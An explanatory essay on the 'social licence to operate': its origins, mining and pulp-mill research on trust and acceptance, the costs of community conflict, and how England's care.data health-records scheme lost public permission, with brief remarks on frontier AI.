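# How public permission for a technology is lost and whether frontier AI can regain it

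## What public permission is and how it differs from legal permission

A company that wants to dig a mine, run a nuclear power station or store medical records needs a government's permission. It also needs the continuing tolerance or approval of the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. Researchers and managers call this a *social licence to operate*, or *social licence* for short. "Public permission" is a plainer name for the same thing, and it fits better when the activity is a whole technology and the people affected are a whole country.

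The word "licence" in "social licence" is a slightly misleading metaphor. A regulator grants a legal licence on a known date, writes down its conditions and has to follow a procedure to revoke it. A social licence has no issuing office or written terms, and people can withdraw it while every permit is still in force. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras, for example, held exploration licences in New Zealand but gave them up in the face of opposition from local Māori tribes and other obstacles (Jenkins, 2018, *Can I See Your Social Licence Please?*).

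### Where the term came from

In 1996 several million tonnes of tailings, the waste slurry left after metal is extracted from ore, poured out of the Marcopper mine into the Boac River in the Philippines. The spill destroyed the region's water supply, and about 20,000 villagers had to leave. The Canadian company Placer Dome, which operated the mine and owned 40% of it, spent US$75 million on the cleanup before selling its share, according to a press article on the campaign site Mines and Communities. The Philippine government had been drafting legislation to encourage mining, but after the spill it tightened the operating conditions and required miners to consult local authorities and indigenous groups.

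Jim Cooney, Placer Dome's director of international and public affairs, used the phrase "social licence" at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. He meant that a mining company needs more than its legal licence from the government, as the conference paper *The social license to operate* (2019) recounts. In CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, Cooney describes two tracks of approval, a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies. He had mines in developing countries in mind, but two decades later Canadian politicians and environmentalists were using the phrase about pipelines in Canada.

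In *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, Vanclay (2026) found that most histories wrongly credit Cooney with coining the phrase. The exact words appear in an education PhD thesis from May 1996, a speech by a Shell director that June, and a newspaper report that August about the head of the National Australia Bank. All three used the phrase casually, as if it were already familiar. Vanclay never found who said it first, but traced it back through the chemical industry and a British inquiry into the future of business, whose 1995 report used "licence to operate" 14 times.

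The idea developed among managers who wanted a name for a business risk, which matters for the objections discussed later. One of the better short definitions comes from staff at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel, who looked for a definition in the late 1990s, could not find one, and settled on "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

### Three licences at once

In *Social License and Environment Protection*, a 2002 working paper that became a journal article in 2004, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton examined whether public permission changes what a company does. They studied 14 pulp mills, which turn wood into the raw material for paper, in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They carried out about 70 interviews, mostly with managers but also with regulators and activists. The industry is a hard test because pulp mills smell and pollute rivers, their profits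 are poor, and customers rarely pay extra for cleaner pulp.

The researchers concluded that a mill operates under three licences at once. Its *legal licence* is its permits and the statutes behind them. Its *economic licence* is the demand from investors, lenders and customers that it make money and sell at a competitive price. Its *social licence* is whatever neighbours, environmental groups and the wider public will accept. One manager said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist."

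Several mills did much more than the law required. One spent $13 million on an odour control system that no regulation called for, and complaints fell from 300 or more a year to about 50. At the nine North American mills where actual water pollution could be compared with the permitted amount, it averaged under 40% of the limit. Part of that gap was a safety margin, because managers feared the publicity from a violation more than the fine.

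The three licences also affect each other, which is probably the most useful part of the study. In 1988 scientists found dioxins, highly toxic by-products of chlorine bleaching, in shellfish near mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace campaigned, consumers worried, and within a year the province had tightened its rules. In 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated organic discharges by the end of 2002. Meanwhile the same public objection reached the mills through the market, as a Greenpeace boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany led some customers to ask Canadian mills for chlorine-free pulp.

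Law also affects how much power public disapproval has. New Zealand's Resource Management Act gave individuals the right to challenge a mill's permit, and one mill then faced 169 submissions and 32 speakers at a public hearing. Residents may well have disliked the mill for years, but the law gave them a way to impose costs on it. Public support can also help a company with regulators. At one polluted American site, environmental groups backed the company's cleanup plan against a reluctant government, and the company estimated that this saved it millions of dollars.

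The best evidence that the social licence has an effect separate from the law's comes from two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and agencies. The cleaner mill stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices and several environmental groups. The dirtier one was the main employer in a small, remote company town, and it belonged to the richer corporation. But this is only one pair of mills, and the researchers picked some mills for their reputations, interviewed activists at only six of the 14 sites, and could not quantify social pressure. Their interviews make a strong case that managers believed in the social licence and spent money on it, but they don't show how much of the industry's improvement came from it.

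There was also a limit to how far firms would go beyond what the law required. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut emissions far below what federal rules later required. Then pulp prices fell, and in 1999 Champion sold the mill. Other firms learned from this and mostly cut emissions only as fast as regulation required.

### The ladder

Gunningham and colleagues treat permission as a pressure on the company. Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the mining industry, focused more on how much permission a company has. Their 2011 model, which Jenkins and others call the pyramid, has four levels separated by thresholds.

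| Level | What the company must have to reach it | What the relationship is like |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | Nothing | People reject the project |
| Accepted | Legitimacy | People tolerate a project that plays by the local rules |
| Approved | Credibility | Company and community have negotiated who does what |
| Shared as the community's own | Trust | People feel that they co-own the project and would share in its losses |

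*Legitimacy* is the belief that an activity and those who run it conform to accepted legal, social and cultural norms, written or not. *Credibility* is the quality of being believed. *Trust* is willingness to be exposed to another party's decisions because one expects it to act competently and in good faith.

The ladder is useful because it separates tolerance from support. A company at the "accepted" level has neighbours who have stopped objecting, which is a much weaker position than having neighbours who would defend it. One mill in the pulp study had such a good local reputation that when Greenpeace considered a campaign there, residents were hostile to Greenpeace, which moved on to easier targets.

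I

t is less clear that the steps always come in this order. People can believe every word a company tells them and still think that it has no business digging up a sacred site, which would be credibility without legitimacy.

### Who can withdraw permission, and how

Nobody can revoke a social licence by sending a letter. Gunningham and colleagues point out that it has no formal means of enforcement, so people who object have to work through something else, usually the company's income or its legal position. The means depend on who is objecting:

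- Neighbours can protest, complain to regulators, sue, and object when a permit comes up for renewal or a plant wants to expand.
- Customers can boycott. This works best on companies with a brand to protect, and on harms that people can connect to the product itself. Dioxin alarmed consumers partly because it was in diapers and coffee filters as well as in rivers.
- Individuals can opt out where a scheme lets them, as patients did with care.data, an English plan to collect medical records that was within the law.
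- Professionals can refuse to take part. A records scheme needs doctors and a laboratory needs scientists, and the Montreal Economic Institute's *The Three Pitfalls of Social Licence* lists trouble in attracting qualified staff and capital among the costs of a bad reputation.
- Voters can reject a technology directly. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a nuclear power station that was already complete.
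- Legislators and ministers can change the law. The Scottish Government announced an "effective ban" on fracking in October 2017 and gave the lack of a social licence as a reason.

Vanclay insists that protest shows a licence is missing, but that a lack of protest doesn't show that anyone has granted one. In the pulp study, one Canadian mill left unsightly effluent drying on a riverbank and ignored strong criticism from a local group because its managers judged that the group had no political leverage and no independent scientific evidence. The residents had not given permission, but they had no way of refusing it.

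### The objection that nobody issues the licence

If no office issues the licence, a company can announce that it has one. Critics have made this point for over a decade. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, describe the term as the mining industry's response to opposition and a way to keep its projects viable. Haines, Bice and colleagues (2022), in *Countering corporate power through social control*, summarise the wider criticism that companies use the term to reassure people while paying only lip service to their concerns. They add that the term leaves open who has the authority to grant the licence, what it contains and what it is worth.

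The most serious problem with the idea of public permission is deciding who has the authority to give it. Haines and colleagues describe research on companies that treated cooperative residents as "mature" enough to represent the community and critical ones as unsuitable. A company that chooses who speaks for the community will usually get permission. Opponents can also misrepresent the community by saying it has refused when part of it has not.

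Some critics complain of the opposite problem. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) raises the concern that opponents of a project can use a term with no agreed meaning to declare the outcome of a proper legal process invalid, and that this threatens the rule of law. Some Australian executives had the term removed from proposed corporate governance guidelines for the country's stock exchange. One of them called the idea "politically correct nonsense". Jenkins would drop the term altogether and keep the more specific ideas behind it, such as the levels of the ladder.

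One of Boutilier's two replies is to make the licence measurable. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) reported on a measurement tool they had tested in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. Boutilier (2017), in *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, shortened it to 12 statements that stakeholders agree or disagree with. If a company's claim to a licence has to be tested by surveying the people the company affects, the claim can't be mere assertion.

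The other reply is that the critics live in different places and are describing different conditions. Boutilier argues in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence* that what a social licence means depends on who holds power. Companies can in effect grant themselves a licence where business dominates, while activists have something close to a veto where civil society does. Under a dictatorship nobody needs a social licence, because the threat of force replaces it. Boutilier puts Australia in the first group, based on its academics' reports, and Canada in the second, which would explain how complaints about self-granted licences and activist vetoes can both be accurate.

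This explains the disagreement well, but it concedes the critics' point wherever business is strong. The survey helps more, although someone still has to decide whom to survey, which raises the authority problem again. Vanclay, who defends the concept, thinks it is only a metaphor and that nobody should measure it. The safest working rule is also Vanclay's, that communities grant a social licence and companies cannot assert that they have one. *The Normativity of Social Licence* points out that even when people do accept a practice, that doesn't settle whether they ought to.

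### From a mine to a whole country

Most of the research concerns a single site. Meesters, Wostyn and colleagues found in *The Social Licence to Operate and the legitimacy of resource extraction* that the literature tends to focus on local stakeholders. Several things change when the activity is a technology that affects a whole nation.

The first difficulty in extending the idea from a mine to a national technology is deciding who belongs to the community. People near a mine can at least be located on a map, though even there *The Social Licence to Operate* distinguishes communities of place, such as people worried about their own river, from communities of interest, such as an international campaign group. Everyone has some standing on a national technology, and nobody can say how many objectors are enough to withhold permission. Agreement at one scale also doesn't guarantee agreement at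 another. Wind power has broad public support in many countries where people living next to proposed wind farms fight them.

It is also harder for an industry to bargain with a country than for a pulp mill to bargain with a town. A mill can invite a community committee to look at its plans, or install scrubbers because the town hates the smell. An industry has no such committee for a country, so parliaments, regulators and journalists stand in for the neighbours. Companies in an industry also share a reputation. Mark Goyder, who ran the British inquiry, wrote in 1993 that individual companies would find their licence affected by how business as a whole behaves.

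People cannot detect many of the risks of a new technology themselves. Anyone can smell a pulp mill, but it took chemists to detect dioxin, which became a public issue only because people had already heard that it was dangerous. Experts, campaigners and the press therefore have a large influence on what the public objects to. People are more accepting when they benefit personally. Peter Gluckman, then chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, observed that people readily accept smartphones despite the loss of privacy because they can see what they gain. They may hesitate over a new drug if they carry the risk and a large company takes much of the benefit.

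Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a technology of this national kind. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, which affect even people who have never used one. Most of the people affected will never meet anyone from the companies, so their permission depends on what they read, what the products do for them and whether they think somebody is overseeing the technology.

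## How people come to accept an industry

Researchers mostly find out whether people accept an industry by asking them. A survey might ask residents to rate their acceptance of a local mine from 0 to 10, then ask about things that could explain the rating, such as noise, jobs, or whether anyone from the company has ever spoken to them. Researchers then work out which answers go with higher or lower acceptance.

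Much of this work builds on a model that Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published in *Resources Policy* in 2014. The ladder of permission describes how much acceptance a company has, and Moffat and Zhang tried to explain where that acceptance comes from.

### The model

Moffat and Zhang surveyed people living near an Australian gas project, in two waves. They measured six things:

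- *Impacts*: what the project had done to the services and facilities that the community relies on.
- *Contact quantity*: how much residents had to do with the company's people.
- *Contact quality*: how good or bad those encounters were.
- *Procedural fairness*: people's sense that they were heard and treated with respect when a decision was made.
- *Trust* in the company.
- *Acceptance* of the project.

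In the model, impacts, contact and procedural fairness raise or lower trust, which raises or lowers acceptance. Impacts can also affect acceptance directly. The links come from social psychology, which has found that contact between groups tends to reduce prejudice, and that people put up with a bad outcome more readily if they had a say in the decision or could follow the reasons for it.

Moffat and Zhang concluded that impacts had little direct effect on acceptance, and that fair treatment and good-quality contact matter alongside limiting the damage because they build trust. If they are right, two households on the same dusty road could hold opposite views of the company, depending on how it had treated them.

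### What a path coefficient means

In this statistical method, called *path analysis*, the researcher first draws the arrows based on theory. Software then estimates the strength of each arrow, called its *path coefficient*. The coefficient normally runs from −1 to +1, and values closer to either end mean a stronger relationship.

Kleene (2020), in *On granting a social license to operate*, a master's thesis, tested the model again with 403 people who lived near a mine in southern Portugal. The estimates were:

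| What might build trust | Path to trust | Effect on acceptance through trust |
|---|---|---|
| Contact quality | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Procedural fairness | 0.62 (probably an error) | 0.21 |
| Contact quantity | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Negative impacts | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |

The 0.32 for contact quality means that if two residents are alike on everything else in the model, and one rates the contact one standard deviation better, that resident will tend to report 0.32 of a standard deviation more trust. A standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are, and here it was about two points on the 0-to-10 scale. So two extra points for contact go with roughly 0.7 extra points of trust.

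The effect on acceptance is the product of the path coefficients. Kleene's figures imply a coefficient of about 0.56 from trust to acceptance, and multiplying this by the 0.32 coefficient leading to trust gives 0.18. That corresponds to about a third of a point on the acceptance scale, which is a real but small effect.

The same multiplication shows that one number in the table doesn't fit. A path of 0.62 from fairness to trust would give fairness an effect on acceptance of about 0.35, but Kleene reports 0.21, which would fit a path of about 0.37. With that path, fairness would still be the strongest of the four, but only slightly ahead of contact quality.

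Kleene also separated trust in the mining company's competence from trust in its integrity. People rated its competence at 8.5 out of 10 and its integrity at 7.1, but trust in its integrity mattered more for acceptance. The figures imply a path to acceptance of about 0.4 from trust in integrity and about 0.2 from trust in competence.

### From one town to a country

The model needed some changes to describe a whole country, where most people have no dealings with a mining company. CSIRO has funded three national surveys of Australians, in 2014, 2017 and 2024. *Australian attitudes toward mining* (Moffat, McCrea and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest, which had 6,448 respondents and scored trust and acceptance from 1 to 5.

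| | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the industry will act responsibly | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Acceptance of the industry | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The researchers' rule of thumb is that a difference of 0.2 or more is statistically significant. By that standard, trust has risen since 2014, and acceptance has risen since 2017 but is barely above where it started.

Procedural fairness was again the strongest predictor of trust, followed by confidence in governance, the belief that governments and the law can hold mining companies to account. This is slightly awkward for any industry that lobbies against regulation, since people trusted mining more when they thought somebody could control it. Moffat had made a similar point about the 2014 survey in CSIRO's *Building trust is key to mining's social licence*, tying public support to laws that give people confidence in the industry's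 conduct.

The third predictor, new in 2024, was whether people thought mining communities could hold the industry to account. Respondents across the country apparently judged the industry partly by how much power people living near mines had over it.

*Distributional fairness*, the belief that the benefits are shared fairly, ranked last among the factors that raised trust. While 72% of Australians agreed that mining would support the country's future prosperity, 52% thought mining communities got a fair share of the benefits and only 35% thought people like themselves did. Perceived environmental damage lowered trust.

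Some factors raised acceptance directly rather than by raising trust. People accepted mining more if they thought its benefits outweighed its harms or that it contributed a lot to the economy, or if they knew that renewable energy needs minerals such as lithium. This helps explain how an industry with middling trust can still have fairly solid acceptance, since people may tolerate a company they don't much trust because they want what it produces.

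Zhang, Moffat and colleagues compared public acceptance of mining in Australia, China and Chile in *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, and included the fair sharing of benefits as a factor. *National level paths to the mining industry's Social Licence to Operate (SLO)* used path analysis on a 2016 survey of 1,091 Finns.

### How far to believe it

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that it is all correlational. The researcher chooses which way the arrows in a path diagram point, and the software can't check their direction. A resident who already trusts the company will probably find its staff pleasant and its consultations fair, in which case trust produces the good ratings, the reverse of what the model assumes. Surveying the same community twice, as Moffat and Zhang did, helps a little, because a later opinion can't cause an earlier one.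 But something else, such as a general liking for business, could still raise every answer.

The answers are also self-reports, so these studies measure perceived procedural fairness. Between 2014 and 2024, Australians' average rating of whether the mining industry listens to and respects communities rose from 3.8 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while their rating of whether people have opportunities to take part in decisions about mining stayed at 4.1. Companies may have listened better, or they may only have become better at appearing to listen, and the survey answers can't show which.

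In Portugal, the correlation between trust and acceptance was 0.55, so trust accounted for about 30% of the variation in acceptance (the square of the correlation). Procedural fairness, contact quality and negative impacts each accounted for 6 or 7% when taken alone. That is respectable for survey research, partly because Kleene measured trust and acceptance with a single question each, which makes the data noisy, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. An evaluation by the consultancy ACIL Allen called a related CSIRO model "highly predictive" after researchers had tested it on a gas project at Narrabri in New South Wales and on communities near landfills in Victoria. In studies of this kind, "predictive" usually means that some answers on a questionnaire predict other answers on it, which is much easier than predicting who will turn up at a blockade.

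The Portuguese residents were also unusually content, with an average acceptance of 8.2 out of 10 and only 12% giving a score of 5 or lower. A study of people who mostly like a mine can't show much about how a company loses permission or might win over a hostile town.

It also matters who pays for these surveys and who answers them. Kleene's data came from a consultancy project. The 2024 national survey was run by Voconiq, a company founded by former CSIRO researchers that helps clients build relationships with communities. These organisations have a reason to find that engagement works, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong. Moffat and colleagues recruited 724 of their respondents through an open call, and these volunteers had much less trust that the industry had society's interests at heart than the representative sample did. People who care enough to volunteer are often critics,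 and they are also the most likely to organise.

Even so, procedural fairness predicted trust in places as different as a Portuguese mining district and Australia, where it did so in all three national surveys. I am fairly confident that people who feel ignored by an industry trust it less, but much less confident about how far a company can raise acceptance by consulting people more.

Acceptance in one place can also change a lot over time. CSIRO (2025) surveyed residents of the Western Downs and eastern Maranoa, two gas-producing areas of Queensland, four times between 2014 and 2024. Since 2016 the share who "approve" or "embrace" coal seam gas has grown, and the share who "reject" or merely "tolerate" it has shrunk. Each survey took place in a different phase of the industry, with a different amount of drilling, so residents may have come to see the companies more favorably or may just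 have had less activity around them.

### What it costs to be without permission

Unlike survey answers, blockades cost companies money. In *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) tried to estimate how much. They interviewed 45 people, mainly from mining, oil and gas companies, and analysed 50 conflicts between mining companies and communities.

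Delay was the most common cost of conflict. Several interviewees said that a large mining project, with a construction budget of $3 billion to $5 billion, loses about $20 million for each week of delayed production. Published accounts of a Latin American mine imply a similar weekly loss, with a nine-month delay in 2010 adding $750 million to costs. At another operation, conflict shut down a few power lines and halted all work, at a cost of $750,000 a day. Even a team that is still exploring for minerals can lose around $10,000 a day when its work is delayed.

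The largest losses came from projects that never went ahead:

- In Argentina, the developers of the Esquel project wrote off $379 million in assets and gave up $1.33 billion in expected reserves.
- In Peru, protesters objected to the destruction of four mountain lagoons for the Minas Conga mine, and the owners suspended construction in 2011 at the government's request. The majority owner, Newmont, reported spending $1.455 billion on it between 2010 and 2012.
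- In India, the Supreme Court ruled that a bauxite mine in Orissa could proceed only if the local village councils agreed. All 12 refused.

Interviewees thought companies most often overlooked the cost of managers' time. One company assumed that the manager of an operation should spend 5% of the working week on risks from communities and other outside groups. At a subsidiary in the Asia-Pacific region, the real figure was as high as 35 to 50%.

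Companies can sometimes regain permission by paying to make a project less harmful. Farmers and townspeople in southern Peru feared that Anglo American's planned Quellaveco mine would threaten their water. After a long negotiation, the company agreed to take water from elsewhere and to restore the river when the mine closes. The redesign raised the estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion, and the increase is a measure of the burden the original plan would have put on other people.

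Conflicts that stopped a project, permanently or temporarily, came disproportionately while companies were still studying whether to build or were building. Once a mine is running, the company has spent its money and the government is collecting revenue, so both have reasons to defend it. Companies that met opposition early were more likely to withdraw or redesign, while those that met it late tended to adjust the plan or add community programmes, which compensate people for the harm without reducing it.

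These figures show what a bad conflict can cost, but not what an average mine should expect to pay. Franks and colleagues picked cases where conflict had dragged on or escalated, so the share of projects that companies suspended or abandoned, 15 of 50, isn't representative of mining as a whole. Many of the sums came from confidential interviews, some of them with staff whose departments gain influence when conflict looks expensive. The figures also cover only the companies' costs, although people died in 21 of the 50 conflicts.

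Companies that know what community conflict costs them don't always behave better. One project's budget included a 50% margin for delays caused by such conflict. Franks and colleagues worry that some firms will get better at budgeting for conflict without addressing its causes.

### An industry that most people never meet

About half of Kleene's respondents had never heard from the mining company, and the path analysis left them out because they had no contact to rate. With a national technology, almost everyone is in that position. Contact quality, one of the two things that clearly built trust in Portugal, can therefore help the industry only with a small number of people.

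The Australian surveys give the best idea of what shapes acceptance when people have no direct dealings with an industry. They would have to judge its fairness second-hand, from whether it seems to listen and how it treats the communities it does deal with. Confidence in regulators should count for more, because people who can't watch a company themselves have to rely on someone else to do it. Acceptance would also depend heavily on whether people think the benefits outweigh the harms, which doesn't require trust. So the model predicts that such an industry can be widely accepted without being much trusted, and that it would lose acceptance if people stopped seeing the benefits or stopped believing in the regulator.

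Knowing someone who works in an industry seems to help people trust it. Australians who knew at least one person working in mining trusted the industry more than those who knew nobody, and their trust had also risen more since 2014. This is surely partly because people who know miners often live in places that mining supports.

Frontier AI is slightly unusual in that many people use its products every day. That use counts as a benefit, but Moffat and Zhang define contact as dealing with the people who run the operation and can change it, and a user can talk to a chatbot for a year without ever being heard by the company that built it. An impressive product is also mainly evidence of competence, and in Portugal trust in the company's competence had only about half as much effect on acceptance as trust in its integrity.

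## How England's care.data scheme lost permission while staying within the law

England's National Health Service (NHS) lost public permission for its care.data scheme between 2013 and 2016, whereas the mining surveys mostly describe people who put up with an industry. The NHS had full legal authority for the scheme, and doctors' organisations backed its aims, but it abandoned the scheme before collecting any records.

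The care.data scheme would have copied information from every family doctor's records in England into one national database. The NHS had collected hospital records centrally since the 1980s, but about 90% of patient care happens outside hospital. Nearly everyone in England is registered with a general practitioner (GP), usually from birth to death. By linking GP and hospital records, researchers could have followed patients after they left hospital, looked for side effects of drugs and compared treatments across the whole population.

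### What the law allowed

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 created the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC) and let NHS England, which oversees the health service's budget and planning, direct the centre to collect confidential data from anyone who provides NHS care. GPs had to hand the data over. Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues (2015) explain in *You hoped we would sleep walk* that a GP who did so didn't breach the duty of confidence, and that the transfer was exempt from the main parts of the Data Protection Act. Neither GPs nor patients had a legal right to stop it.

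Every month the centre would have taken each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, along with coded entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and blood pressure. Presser, Hruskova and colleagues note in *Care.data and access to UK health records* that NHS England excluded handwritten notes and the most sensitive codes, such as those for HIV and abortion. The centre needed the identifiers to match GP records to hospital ones. It would have replaced them with a pseudonym before giving the data to approved outsiders, including universities and companies. A company that combined the pseudonymised data with other information could still sometimes work out whose record it was.

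Patients could object to care.data only because a minister had promised that they could. The National Data Guardian's *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016) dates the promise to April 2013, when the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced what became the *type 1* objection. This kept a patient's data inside the GP practice. In September the HSCIC added a *type 2* objection, under which it could receive a patient's data but not release the data in identifiable form. Care.data was an *opt-out* scheme, so it included anyone who did not object. The opt-out was not in the Act, and the data protection regulator had no power to enforce it.

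### Eight weeks' notice, then a leaflet

In August 2013 NHS England gave GPs eight weeks to tell their patients about the scheme, with no extra money. The Data Protection Act required practices to tell patients about new uses of their information, but the 2012 Act required them to send the data whether or not patients had heard. A Warwickshire GP who had chaired a doctors' committee on IT said practices would be sued one way or the other.

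Some practices considered a boycott, and NHS England took over informing the public with a £2 million campaign. In January 2014 it sent a leaflet, *Better information means better care*, to 26.5 million homes. The name care.data appeared only in a pointer to a website. The leaflet included no opt-out form, so patients who wanted to object had to speak to their practice. It covered the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the HSCIC had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. An independent oversight panel advised that the leaflet wasn't fit for purpose, but it had already gone to the printers. Copies weren't addressed to anyone by name, and some arrived tucked inside takeaway menus. In a BBC poll of 860 adults that February, only 29% remembered receiving one.

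### The pauses, the insurers and the closure

By mid-February the doctors' trade union, the British Medical Association (BMA), was calling for a stronger publicity campaign, and the campaign group 38 Degrees was threatening to organise a mass opt-out. On 18 February 2014 NHS England postponed the first collection from April to the autumn.

The insurance story broke too late to have caused the first pause, but it made the scheme much harder to revive. According to the timeline in Childs and McLeod (2015), *A case example of public trust in online records*, the *Daily Telegraph* reported on 24 February that the HSCIC's predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, had given hospital data to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for people who calculate insurance risks. The next day the House of Commons Health Committee held its first hearing on care.data and widened its inquiry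 to cover all handling of NHS patient data.

The story was partly right. In January 2012 the Information Centre had supplied the actuaries with pseudonymised records of hospital admissions from 1989 to 2010, for £2,220. The actuaries used them for a report to help price critical illness insurance. None of the records came from care.data, which had not started. Partridge's *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (2014) described the belief that insurers could easily get hold of personal medical records as a "wide misunderstanding".

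The HSCIC had asked Nick Partridge, one of its directors, to check what its predecessor had released. He also found four data agreements with three reinsurers, which insure insurers. Of 3,059 releases between 2005 and 2013, 588 (19%) had gone to private companies. The records didn't show who had received two of the releases, though staff later resolved both cases.

Partridge also wrote that no individual had ever complained of a breach of confidentiality. Barbara Keeley, a member of parliament, disputed this at a hearing recorded in the Health Committee's *Handling NHS patient data* (2014). She cited Helen Wilkinson, whose hospital record wrongly listed her as an alcoholic. The hospital had passed the error to a private company, and Wilkinson withdrew from the NHS altogether. Keeley had also heard from a man who had withheld information from his doctor because he feared where it would end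 up.

Parliament responded with the Care Act 2014, which allowed data releases only for health care, adult social care or the promotion of health. This seems to rule out using the data to price life insurance, although Sterckx and colleagues thought the boundary was unclear and that drug companies could still get data. NHS England replaced the national launch with trials in four areas covering 265 practices and 2 million patients. The oversight panel then listed 27 questions that needed answers before the trials could go ahead, and in March 2015 NHS England put off collecting any data until after the general election.

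That September Hunt asked Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, to recommend security standards and a simpler opt-out. Caldicott published her review on 6 July 2016. The same day the minister George Freeman announced in *Review of health and care data security and consent* that NHS England was closing care.data. His stated reason was that Caldicott's opt-out model went further than the scheme's own. In a later answer, printed in UKPOL's *2016 Parliamentary Question to the Department of Health* (2016), a minister confirmed that no data had ever left a GP practice under care.data.

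### How many people said no

Piel, Parkes and colleagues (2018) tabulated the official counts in *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*. In July 2016, the month the scheme closed, there were 1,494,565 type 1 objections (2.6%) and 1,263,738 type 2 objections (2.2%) among 57,111,251 registered patients. Some patients made both, so between 2.6% and 4.8% of patients objected.

The 2.6% opt-out rate is a poor measure of how many people agreed, because only those who had heard of the scheme could refuse it. If only the 29% who remembered the leaflet could have opted out, the rate among them would be about 9%. That is probably too high, since many more people heard about the scheme from the press, but it shows how much the rate depends on awareness. Vanclay's point that a lack of protest doesn't show permission also applies to a lack of opt-outs.

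Some objections came from GPs who opted out every patient who didn't ask to stay in. England had about 7,400 practices with roughly 7,700 patients each, so a single GP could add thousands of objections. Piel and colleagues found 24 practices where more than half the patients had opt-outs by December 2017, and doubted that everyone in the most extreme ones had asked for one.

The scheme's main weakness was that it needed thousands of practices to cooperate. In a February 2014 survey of 427 GPs by the trade magazine *Pulse*, 8% said they would opt out all their patients, even though they could lose their contract for it. If 8% of practices had done so, about 4.6 million people would have dropped out, three times the number of type 1 objections. *Pulse*'s respondents may have been angrier than most GPs, and some might not have carried out the threat, but NHS England could hardly ignore it.

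Missing patients could also have damaged the research. Among hospital outpatients, 4.6% of black patients had made a type 2 objection, compared with 2.9% of white patients and 1.9% of Asian patients. Regional rates ranged from 0.6% in West Yorkshire to 11.5% in Greater Manchester. A study of pollution around one airport could therefore go wrong even if few people had objected nationally. Still, a database covering more than 95% of the population would have been extremely useful, so the gaps don't explain the scheme's closure.

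NHS England paused the scheme within weeks of sending the leaflets because doctors, campaigners and the press objected, and Parliament then took up the issue. This pressure is a better explanation for why the scheme stopped than the opt-outs, since each opt-out protected one patient's record, while those groups could hold up all 57 million. The opt-outs mattered more as evidence of whether the NHS kept its word. *Understanding the care.data conundrum* (Vezyridis and Timmons, 2017) reports that the HSCIC at first had no way of processing the opt-outs and took over a year to start on 1.5 million of them.

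### Three failures of trust

*The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) gives the most detailed explanation that uses the idea of a social licence. It starts from studies of why people volunteer for medical research. Volunteers rarely study the consent form, and go by whether the people asking seem trustworthy, whether somebody is regulating the research, and whether it will do some good. Carter and colleagues call the signs people rely on *warrants of trust*. A consent form can be one even if nobody reads it closely, because it shows that the researchers thought they ought to ask.

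They argue that care.data's warrants, the signs that it could be trusted, were defective. The leaflet looked like junk mail, left out the risks and didn't make clear who would get the data. GPs had neither the time nor the information to discuss the scheme, and the public had few chances to influence the policy. On this account, people could have accepted care.data while knowing very little about it, if the signs had been right.

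The scheme also broke with what people expected of their GP. Patients tell GPs things they may tell nobody else, on the understanding that the information stays with the people treating them. Under care.data, GPs would have passed some of it on every month. The 2012 Act changed GPs' legal duties, but patients had described their symptoms on the old understanding.

Finally, people had reason to doubt that care.data was a public good. Five of NHS England's six aims for the scheme concerned things like patient choice and better care, but the sixth was to drive economic growth by making England the default location for health research. People who share their records so that others get better treatment may not want to share them for economic growth or a company's profit. Private contractors also provide some NHS services, so even a promise to keep data "within the NHS" could be unclear.

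This explanation is limited because Carter and colleagues applied existing research to a scheme that had already stalled. They didn't survey patients, and they can't say which of the three failures mattered most. The studies they rely on were also mostly of people who had agreed to take part in a particular project.

Vezyridis and Timmons point out that QResearch, ResearchOne and the Clinical Practice Research Datalink already used GP records for research without a comparable outcry. Practices chose to join these databases, patients had one simple opt-out, and the users were largely academic. This fits Carter and colleagues' account, but care.data differed in all three respects at once, so the comparison can't show how much each one mattered.

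One of those databases, the Datalink, planned to link GP records to hospital data and even a supermarket's loyalty cards, and to sell access to drug companies and industries outside health care. Van Staa and colleagues report in the *BMJ* that this plan later stalled too. That suggests the purpose and the buyers matter, although care.data had by then made people suspicious of any such project.

### Information outside its setting

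Vezyridis and Timmons use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone gave it, not that it stays secret. A patient expects a GP to tell a hospital consultant about a heart condition, but would be shocked if the GP told the patient's employer. To assess a new system, one asks whose information it is, who passes it on, who receives it and on what terms.

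| | Seeing the GP | care.data |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | The patient's | The patient's |
| Who passes it on | The patient | The GP practice, because the law requires it |
| Who receives it | The GP and others giving care | The HSCIC, then approved researchers, NHS bodies and companies |
| On what terms | In confidence, for the patient's own care | Every month unless the patient objects, for research, planning and economic growth |

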